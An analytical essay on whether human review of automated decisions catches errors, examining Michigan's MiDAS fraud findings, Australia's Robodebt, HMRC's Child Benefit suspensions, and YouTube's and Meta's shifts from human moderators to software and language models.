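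Green first objects that people usually cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police officers in London thought that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges override risk-assessment software, they often detain defendants it recommended for release, and they do so more readily if the defendant is Black. Explaining the software's answer to people doesn't reliably help and can make them trust wrong answers more.

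Green's second objection is that if review does not catch errors, a rule requiring it reassures the public about software that an agency perhaps should not use at all. The rule also shifts blame from the managers who chose the software to the employee who signed the decision. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than a judge's freedom to ignore it.

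The Allegheny studies provide the most direct evidence against the first objection. Green mentions the earlier study but gives more weight to research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. These findings are compatible because someone comparing two photographs, unlike the Allegheny staff, has little information beyond what the software has already used. Green's evidence against human review is therefore strongest when reviewers only re-examine the same data, and weaker when they can investigate.

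Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers involve people in automated decisions for several reasons, not only to correct errors. A person can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat someone with dignity or slow a process down, so a reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful. But this defence of human review works only if the organisation states which purpose the reviewer serves, and it doesn't help someone who has been told that an expert checked their case for mistakes.

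Green proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and let the public review and approve the plan before the agency may proceed. He does not want agencies to replace their reviewers with software. An agency could write an empty justification as easily as it could appoint a reviewer with nothing to do, and a public body approving such plans could be as hurried as the DHS official. The proposal would still have an advantage over a general promise of human review, because the agency would have to specify in advance what its staff will check. If a plan for the student records had described only a comparison of identities, readers could have seen, before anyone lost their status, that nobody would consider whether a speeding ticket justified ending a student's record.

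## What happened when benefit agencies removed the human check?

Benefit agencies in Michigan, Australia and the United Kingdom cut back the human check between a flag and a penalty, then wrongly took money from many people. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the reduced checking, because the agencies changed other things too. Michigan and Australia used a bad method of estimating income, and the British tax authority searched five years of travel history instead of one. Only the British figures are detailed enough to estimate the effect of the check separately.

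### Michigan: silence counted as fraud

Until 2013, examiners at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided whether a discrepancy in a claim amounted to fraud. In a questionnaire, they described the allegation, warned claimants that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, and asked for handwritten answers. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The consultancy CSG reported that examiners were reluctant to impose such a harsh penalty and advised the agency to change that culture. These details come from a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by five claimants.

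The state also had financial reasons to look harder for fraud. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state auditor found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

In 2012 the agency laid off about 400 people, a third of its workforce. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state did this in favour of computerised processes. But officials said at the time that the economy had improved and that both claims and the federal money for handling them had fallen, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012). Michigan Public (2012) put the saving at about $35 million a year. The layoffs may therefore have had little to do with the new software, but they left fewer people to check its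 work. The automation itself was deliberate. According to Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible.

The new system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had declared, and if the two disagreed, it issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post, and if they did not, the system recorded fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated the mistake was unintentional, because MiDAS could not judge intent. The form no longer explained the allegation or warned that silence would count as fraud. MiDAS usually made its findings at night, and claimants then had 30 days to appeal before the agency could take their tax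 refunds and part of their wages.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. Bridge Magazine reports that the agency often posted the accusation to an online account long after the person's benefits had ended, when they had no reason to check the account. A missing reply was therefore very weak evidence of fraud, but an examiner no longer had to consider why the person hadn't replied.

CSG had suggested partial automation, in which MiDAS would propose decisions and an examiner would review them. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. This would have been better than no review, but requiring extra work only for disagreement encourages reviewers to agree.

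### Wages spread over thirteen weeks

CSG did recommend another harmful practice, income spreading. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter. If they gave no weekly details and the claimant provided no credible ones, the agency divided the total evenly over the quarter.

Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014. According to the lawsuit described by Bridge Magazine, he earned $9,407.13 between the start of that quarter and the layoff, and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Spread evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is about $724 a week, which made it look as if he had been working while he claimed benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000 and seized a tax refund of about $8,500.

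Grifka's lawyers argued that anyone who looked at the file could have seen the mistake. Grifka says he visited the agency's office three times with his payslips and layoff notice and spoke to three different employees, who only told him to fill in forms. The agency still had staff who could check payslips, but none of those he met corrected the finding. The state returned the money in the summer of 2015.

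Government Technology reports that a fault in importing records also led MiDAS to accuse people based on incomplete data, and that officials should have known about this more than a year before they stopped the automated findings.

Fraud findings rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015. The agency also used MiDAS to re-examine claims from as early as 2007, so part of the increase came from checking more claims.

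### Which findings the 93% covers

The best-known statistic about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a check of only some of the 53,633 cases that the system flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The agency re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had decided the re-examined cases without staff. Kohl mistakenly applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings from the period.

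The agency later reviewed the rest, apart from 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
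| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) gives the overall percentage. If the 40,195 cases include the 22,427 from the first check, the agency reversed only about 74% of the remaining computer findings, so the first batch had a higher error rate than the rest.

The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, and so could still owe money after the reversal. The mistaken fraud findings were nonetheless serious errors, because a finding of intent triggered the penalty. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants in the lawsuit, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

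### What the comparison of 85% with 44% can show

About 15 in 100 findings made by the computer alone survived the review, compared with 56 in 100 of those that had gone to an investigator. At face value, an investigator cut the share of wrong findings by nearly half, from 85 in 100 to 44. If the flags in both groups were equally good to begin with, the investigators multiplied the odds of a finding being right by about seven. In the earlier invented example with a million cases, the reviewers multiplied them by 18.

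But the flags may not have been equally good. The agency did not refer cases to investigators at random, and it has not explained how it chose which cases to refer. Investigators may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, which would have been easier to decide correctly.

The figures also leave out every case that an investigator dropped, because both rows of the table count only findings of fraud. The table therefore can't show how many false accusations investigators prevented.

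It is even unclear which findings staff actually made. In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted about 22,000 automated cases and 28,000 with some staff involvement (*Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with Legislature*, 2017). Six months later the automated group had nearly doubled. Part of the increase may come from counting cases instead of people, since one person could have several cases. In the lawsuit, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the log listed them under "batch", the system's label for an automatic step, and showed several steps within seconds of each other between 8 pm and 1 am.

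When staff did decide cases, they often used the same rules as the software. The court noted that examiners applied the agency's "logic trees", which required them to treat a missing reply as fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports an interim count of findings that involved staff. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Excluding those reversals, the agency reversed about 20% of the remaining findings.

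These errors were correlated because the staff and the software relied on the same averaged wages. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had since reached the claimant and learned something new.

The 47.5% may also overstate how many of the accusations were false. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency could not prove it.

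In this comparison, findings that involved an investigator held up considerably better than those that did not, and they would have held up better still if the investigators had used actual weekly wages. The comparison can't show how many wrong findings the agency would have avoided by sending all its flags to investigators.

### How Michigan repaired the process

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off its automated fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have decided all fraud cases and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A settlement in 2017 ended income spreading. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer and reduced the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

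The review led to $20.8 million in refunds. In January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, who had waited almost nine years. By then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Kohl adds that the agency kept collecting from some people who had missed the appeal deadline, even though it had apologised for the false accusations.

The review covered only findings from before the repair, so it doesn't show how accurate the restored process is. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions that came before them, but this figure includes cases other than fraud and depends on who appealed.

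### Australia: a debt calculated from an average

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with tax office records, and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers examined the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and made enquiries before deciding whether the person owed anything.

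The scheme known as Robodebt removed most of this work. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued in several versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. The government hoped to save billions of dollars. From September 2016, when an online platform was introduced, recipients had to explain discrepancies themselves. If they did not, the department could calculate a debt by averaging their annual income, then use debt collectors or take their tax refund to recover it.

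Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. That averages A$1,000 over each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Averaging works for people whose pay hardly changes, but many people claim benefits because their pay has stopped.

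The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, counted 433,000 victims. No percentage comparable to Michigan's is available. Michigan re-examined individual cases, while the Australian totals count people affected by a method that had no legal basis, including some who may have been overpaid.

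### The formula and the lost review

Robodebt used a bad formula and removed the officers who could have caught its mistakes. Either change alone would probably have done less damage.

If the department had averaged incomes only to make its shortlist and had kept the officers' checks, the main harm would have been wasted enquiries. An officer who asked the student in the example for her payslips would have seen within minutes that she owed nothing.

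Restoring human review would not have been enough without also removing the formula. Keeping the officers would not have helped if they had accepted the average as proof. Michigan's staff did something very similar, and averaged wages accounted for most of the reversals in their cases. The debts would also have been unlawful even if an officer had approved them.

Automation also removed a limit on how many people a faulty method could harm, a limit that had held regardless of how well officers judged the files. The officers could handle only about 20,000 files a year, so they would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Even careless officers would have harmed fewer people before somebody noticed that the method was wrong.

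The A$750 million cannot be divided between the two causes. That would require giving a random sample of the debt files to officers working under the old rules and counting how many debts they rejected.

### Repayments in Australia

Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and a year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) puts the 2020 settlement at more than A$1.8 billion, presumably because it includes debts the government cancelled.

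The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Its findings led to an appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

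### HMRC's pilot with experienced staff

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find families who had moved abroad, using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

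For a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline records from the previous 12 months and sent back the details of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records come mostly from details that passengers give before a flight, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left. Someone who flies out and returns by ferry can also appear to have stayed abroad.

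HMRC knew about such gaps, so it added a check by experienced compliance staff. They looked up each flagged claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers report wages and deduct tax. If the claimant had kept working in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying the benefit. Staff had to use some judgement because a PAYE entry can also be a pension or a salary from an international employer, and company directors may be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The check cleared 527 of 4,183 people.

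HMRC immediately suspended the payments of the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. So even in the pilot, HMRC did only part of its checking before it acted. Of these people, 2,245 (61%) turned out to be ineligible. HMRC considered this a strong result, because the rate was 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took it as confirmation that immediate suspension was right. But the other 1,411 (39%) were entitled to the money and had gone without it while they gathered evidence.

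### Why the check moved to the end

HMRC had extra money to recruit staff for the full programme, and it planned to use people with compliance experience from its tax credits work. When they were not available in time, it used temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them to do before opening an enquiry, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension.

The people running the programme agreed on this at a workshop in May 2025. An internal audit later found that nobody senior was responsible for the whole programme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing, and the rules did not require it to once the pilot was over.

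Two other things changed. For trips to most European countries, claimants received an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched the previous five years of travel records instead of the last 12 months. HMRC had not planned the longer search and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants flagged was about the same as before, so nothing had seemed unusual.

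HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. A member of staff opened each enquiry and suspended the payment, following guidance. This may well be accurate, but staff no longer had to check the record most likely to show that the flag was wrong. Upfront checks removed only 5% of the matches, for instance if the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad. For everyone else, the human decision to suspend payments was close to a nominal review.

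### How much of the increase came from the missing check

Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended the payments of 23,794 claimants. When the problems became obvious, it carried out a simpler version of the PAYE check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments automatically. Another 8,829 people proved their eligibility in other ways. Altogether, 14,156 of the suspended claimants (59%) were entitled to the money.

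The 5,327 make it possible to estimate what would have happened if HMRC had kept the check at the start. Those claimants would not have been suspended at all, so they have to come out of both the number suspended and the number eligible:

| | Suspended | Eligible among them | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with the check first | 3,656 | 1,411 | 38.6% |
| First rollout, as it happened | 23,794 | 14,156 | 59.5% |
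| First rollout, if the check had come first | 18,467 | 8,829 | 47.8% |

The share of suspensions that were wrong rose by about 21 percentage points between the pilot and the rollout. By this calculation, the removal of the human check accounts for nearly 12 of those points and other causes for about 9.

If the rollout had kept the human check and matched the pilot's error rate, about 7,100 of the 18,467 suspensions would still have been wrong. So roughly half of the 14,156 wrong suspensions came from applying the pilot's error rate to many more people. Removing the check added 5,327, and the other causes added about 1,700.

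The estimate of the check's effect could be too high. The National Audit Office said the late check was less strict than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. It cleared 22% of cases, compared with 13% in the pilot. If a strict check had also cleared only 13% in the rollout, and the other claimants cleared by the late check had proved their eligibility later, about 54% of the suspensions would still have been wrong. The check would then account for about 6 of the 21 points.

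It could also be too low. The late check covered only cases still open, so it could not clear people who had already sent in their documents and had their payments restored. An early check would have spared some of them too.

### The rest of the increase

The five-year window probably explains some of the remaining 9 points. It could flag a family that had spent four months abroad in 2021 and had lived in the UK since. It also made HMRC more likely to suspend payments for a child born after the trip. The two causes overlap, because the longer window produced more false flags at the same time as HMRC removed the PAYE check that would have cleared some of these families.

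HMRC's explanation is that eligibility became easier to prove. From late October, claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some people who had moved abroad may therefore count as eligible, in which case fewer than 59% of the suspensions were wrong.

But the stricter rules in the pilot may have caused the opposite error. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and they count as ineligible. Some may have been living in the UK but missed the letter or failed to find the papers in time. The true share of wrong suspensions in the pilot could therefore have been higher than 39%, but the published figures do not show whether it was.

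Northern Ireland attracted much of the publicity because the data showed people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin as never having returned. This was a serious fault, but only around 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland. Even if all of them had been eligible, they would have made up less than 6% of the wrong suspensions.

The National Audit Office said in its summary that over 8,000 genuine claimants had lost their payments without warning. That number apparently leaves out the 5,327 claimants cleared by the late check, whose payments had also been suspended.

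### Savings, calls and the restart

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had originally assumed savings of £128 million for the year, based on far more enquiries. It has not yet published revised costs, so it is unclear whether starting without experienced staff saved any money. HMRC answered more than 22,500 calls about the programme, almost one for each suspended claimant.

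Complaints were a poor warning sign. HMRC pointed out that they had stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. Calls were more informative, and rose from 8% to 13% of open enquiries in the week beginning 29 September 2025. HMRC recognised around the middle of October that it had to act, yet in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most of any week.

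HMRC then reacted much faster than Michigan or Australia had. At the end of October it stopped opening enquiries, apologised, and gave people four more weeks to reply. It also trained the new staff to do the simplified PAYE check, which they finished by mid-November. Since inexperienced staff could do this version of the check, HMRC could have introduced it before suspending anyone. By the end of December it had closed 93% of eligible claimants' cases, leaving about 1,000 people waiting into the new year.

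The programme restarted in March 2026 with the PAYE check back at the beginning. HMRC now writes to claimants first and suspends payments only if they do not reply within a month. It has also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and it now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. With these changes, the filter makes fewer mistakes and claimants can correct the rest before losing any money.

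HMRC restarted the programme in stages, with a separate team checking every case. It began with 50 new enquiries a week and moved to 100 a week in the second half of April. At 100 a week, it would need more than four years to open as many enquiries as it did between August and October 2025. It still expects to reach its original long-term savings of £366 million by 2030, a figure that assumes it finds about 75,000 ineligible claims. To reach it, HMRC will have to make the programme many times larger, and it plans to bring in the experienced compliance officers gradually as the programme grows.

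## What happened when online platforms cut human moderators?

Online platforms have cut human review on a larger scale than any benefit agency. When the pandemic kept YouTube's reviewers at home in the spring of 2020, its software removed far more videos without human review, and appeals began to succeed twice as often. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to make a similar change in 2025 and 2026, moving much of its human review to language models. It says the models make fewer mistakes than people, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check. Wrongly deleting a post usually does less harm than wrongly stopping a benefit payment, but it happens much more often. Meta estimates that it removed more than 50 million items by mistake in one quarter of 2025.

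### From upload to appeal

Platforms detect prohibited posts mainly by matching and classification. Matching software turns a picture or video into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known prohibited material. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, gives the example of PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to find child sexual abuse images. Matching finds only copies of known material. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can also recognise new material, but it makes more mistakes.

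Kayyali describes hate-speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer when their confidence is moderate and remove it automatically only when their confidence is very high. This is the two-threshold design that follows from Chow's rule. Meta also uses software to order the reviewers' queue, putting the most serious, fastest-spreading and most probable violations first. Users can appeal the removal of their posts. At YouTube, appeals go to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

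Platforms differ in how much they leave to software. YouTube says that in most cases its systems only flag a video, and a trained reviewer then decides what to do with it. The reviewer may keep a video online for its educational or documentary value. Facebook, by contrast, took down 23.8 million posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The automated share was 99% for spam but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, where a post's meaning depends more on its context.

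### YouTube in the spring of 2020

Normally, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced when it lost most of that capacity. It could rely less on software and act only on what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Or it could "cast a wider net" and remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some broke no rule. YouTube chose the second option because it put viewers' safety first. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it considered missing a harmful video most dangerous.

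The counts come from YouTube's transparency reports. MyJoyOnline gives the number of appeals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of videos reinstated. For comparison, the last row shows a later quarter, for which Google had published figures by March 2025.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of appeals | Reinstated, as a share of removals |
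|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 49% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 0.8% |

Removals rose by 87% by these counts, although YouTube claimed that they had more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose much more, from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

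The removals almost certainly became less accurate. Creators appealed just under 3% of them in both quarters, and people still decided the appeals, but the share that succeeded doubled. The true error rate is unknown because nobody appealed the other 97%. If just one in ten of those removals was a mistake, there would be another 1.1 million mistakes beyond the 161,000 that YouTube corrected.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the missing reviewers, since YouTube widened the filter at the same time, much as HMRC later did with its travel records. The counts don't show how many harmful videos the wider filter caught that would otherwise have stayed online.

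YouTube reduced the harm of each mistake. A removal normally brings a strike, a formal penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of the creator's whole channel. For videos that no person had reviewed, YouTube issued strikes only when it was very confident, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, kept its fourfold penalty when it automated its fraud findings. YouTube's leniency also makes its appeal figures harder to interpret, because creators who lost a video but received no strike had less reason to appeal.

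By September 2020 YouTube was bringing its moderators back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people (Tubefilter, 2020). The episode helps show what happens when a company loses its human reviewers but keeps a filter built to work with them. It is a poor guide to what software can do today, because the classifiers of 2020 were much worse at satire and context than current language models.

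### How Meta replaced its reviewers

Meta first changed its automated filters. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that they would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and that for less serious violations the company would wait for a user to complain. Mistaken removals then fell by half, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), but total removals also fell, in some areas by as much as half. Where both halved, a removal was as likely to be wrong as before, and there were fewer mistakes only because Meta removed less. Meta's estimates of how much prohibited material remained on its platforms hardly changed in most areas, so the new filter settings may have let little more of it through.

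In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that these vendors are companies, such as Accenture, whose staff review posts for Meta.

The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that language models were already handling half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same Financial Times article, places the first half of the shift in 2025. Both mention expected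 savings of billions of dollars, but Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to quality.

The number of moderators who have gone is harder to establish. The first to lose their jobs were mainly employees of contractors whose agreements Meta did not renew. Meta also laid off 10% of its own workforce in May 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, but that figure covers the whole company. Employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November 2026 said some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people. One had tried to raise a problem with a team and found that the team no longer existed, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*.

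Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the safeguards the company promised. AI would take the lead in enforcement only after it had consistently outperformed the existing systems in all tests, including comparisons with Meta's most experienced reviewers. Meta would keep monitoring each model after launch. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the most serious decisions, such as the final ruling when a user appeals against the loss of an account. Meta did not explicitly promise a human ruling on appeals over single posts.

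These safeguards depend on the kind of reviewers Meta is cutting. Before Meta launches a new classifier, it records what the software would have done to current posts, and human reviewers judge whether those decisions would have been right. This is a sensible test because it doesn't remove anyone's posts. The models also learn from examples of human decisions. Meta says it plans to strengthen its own specialist team. That may be enough, but the team would have to stay large and varied enough to judge posts in every language the models cover.

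### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta says that its latest models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that break no rule. An insider told the Financial Times that the models also hide harmless posts without deleting them, and that a change this fast needed more oversight. Critics inside the company said it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes.

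Both sides have weaknesses as sources. The employees know the system from the inside, but each sees only a small part of it, and they may fear for their jobs. Meta has the data but also a large financial interest in the result. Infobae (2026) points out that the available accounts of the tests leave out how Meta ran them, which languages they covered and what counted as a mistake, and that no independent body has verified the figures.

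Each of these gaps could change what the claim means. A "mistake" might mean only a wrongful removal, or it might also include a violation that the model missed. The models were also trained on reviewers' past decisions, so if the test treated reviewers' judgments as correct, it would miss any errors the models had copied from them.

An average can also hide areas that got worse. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 about scams and nudity and 100 about political posts. If the models make 720 and 150, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes about politics rise by half. Meta and its employees could then both be right. The early results Meta published in March do come from areas such as scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. For solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the newer average includes results like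 that, the gains elsewhere must have been much smaller, and some areas may have got worse.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions are made. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, Meta would be back at the old total once the models made 15% more decisions. One employee worried mainly that automated systems work so fast that their mistakes reach many more users.

The comparison is also between a model and a person, and it does not account for how often the model makes the same errors as the filter whose flags it reviews.

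Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would also help to estimate how much prohibited content remains on its platforms. This could make the estimates cheaper and more frequent. But if similar models both remove posts and label the posts sampled for the estimates, the estimates will leave out any type of violation that both models miss.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board, the body that rules on disputed decisions by Meta, say they think Meta's new systems could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and spare people from looking at the worst material, although they also see risks. Former moderators in Kenya, whom contractors paid as little as $1.50 an hour, have sued Meta and described post-traumatic stress from the images they had to watch. In June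 2026 the Board recommended more effective appeals for people who lose an account, with human review of difficult cases.

### Repro Uncensored's incident counts

News reports often support the employees' warnings with figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group counted 81 cases in 2024, 210 in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but reports differ on what the last figure covers. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes 657 account removals on Meta's platforms. Infobae, relying on another site's description of the group's report, gives 657 incidents on all platforms in 44 countries, 514 of them on Meta. The monthly number of Meta cases is more than six times as high as in 2025 if Arab48 is right, and about five times as high if Infobae is.

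Neither reading gives an error rate, because the count has no denominator and doesn't come from a random sample. Repro Uncensored collects cases through a reporting form and describes its published list as a selection. More people use such a form once newspapers have written about it. The group may also have widened its scope. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 2025 figure covered removals and severe restrictions affecting groups concerned with gender, health and justice. The 2026 reports also mention political accounts in Brazil and Turkey.

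The documented cases may include some that were not mistakes or that software did not cause. Meta says that most of the Brazilian removals followed court orders or election rules. In another case on the group's list, opponents filed coordinated copyright complaints against about 100 Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations.

The count is also tiny compared with Meta's operations. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, most of them presumably fake, and restored about 860,000 after complaints. A few hundred cases could be the visible part of a serious problem or rare exceptions. They are still useful for deciding which groups to examine in a proper sample.

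The cases are more informative about appeals. Users reportedly appealed in 296 incidents, but the group could document a reply in only 98 and does not know whether people wrote those replies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an official alternative, an independent body that hears disputes between European users and social media platforms. According to MyJoyOnline, the body examined 4,600 disputed bans from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100. Without that evidence, the body can hardly tell whether a ban was right.

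### Error figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The best-known figure from the law is that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of their decisions in its first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. That figure is hard to interpret without the total number of decisions.

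Meta's report for the first half of 2025 says the company later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram together, a figure it calls the "automation overturn rate". For Facebook posts, the rate was higher than this in all 24 languages listed. Slovenian had the lowest, at 5.9%, while English had 10.7%, German 18.5%, Italian 23.1% and Maltese 24.7%. The overall figure is probably so low because it includes huge numbers of fake accounts and other items that have no language and that nobody tries to recover.

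The language figures only weakly support the view that software does worst outside English. Eleven languages have a higher rate than English, but twelve have a lower one, including small languages such as Estonian and Irish. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that users rarely complain. Meta acknowledges that some errors are never reversed and that some reversals do not correct an error.

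The report has no equivalent rate for removals by human reviewers, which would be the obvious comparison. Its complaint figures allow a rough substitute, because Facebook automates some rules much more than others:

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed automatically | Posts restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 55% |
| Sexual solicitation | 645,031 | 78% | 58% |
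| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16% |

Complaints succeeded far more often where software made most of the decisions. This would be expected if reviewers had prevented mistakes, but the rules also differ in other ways. It is fairly easy to settle on a second look whether a picture shows a nude person, whereas an insult often remains a matter of opinion, so Facebook may be more willing to reverse its decisions about nudity. Spam does not fit the pattern well, because software made 99% of the decisions but only 27% of complaints succeeded.

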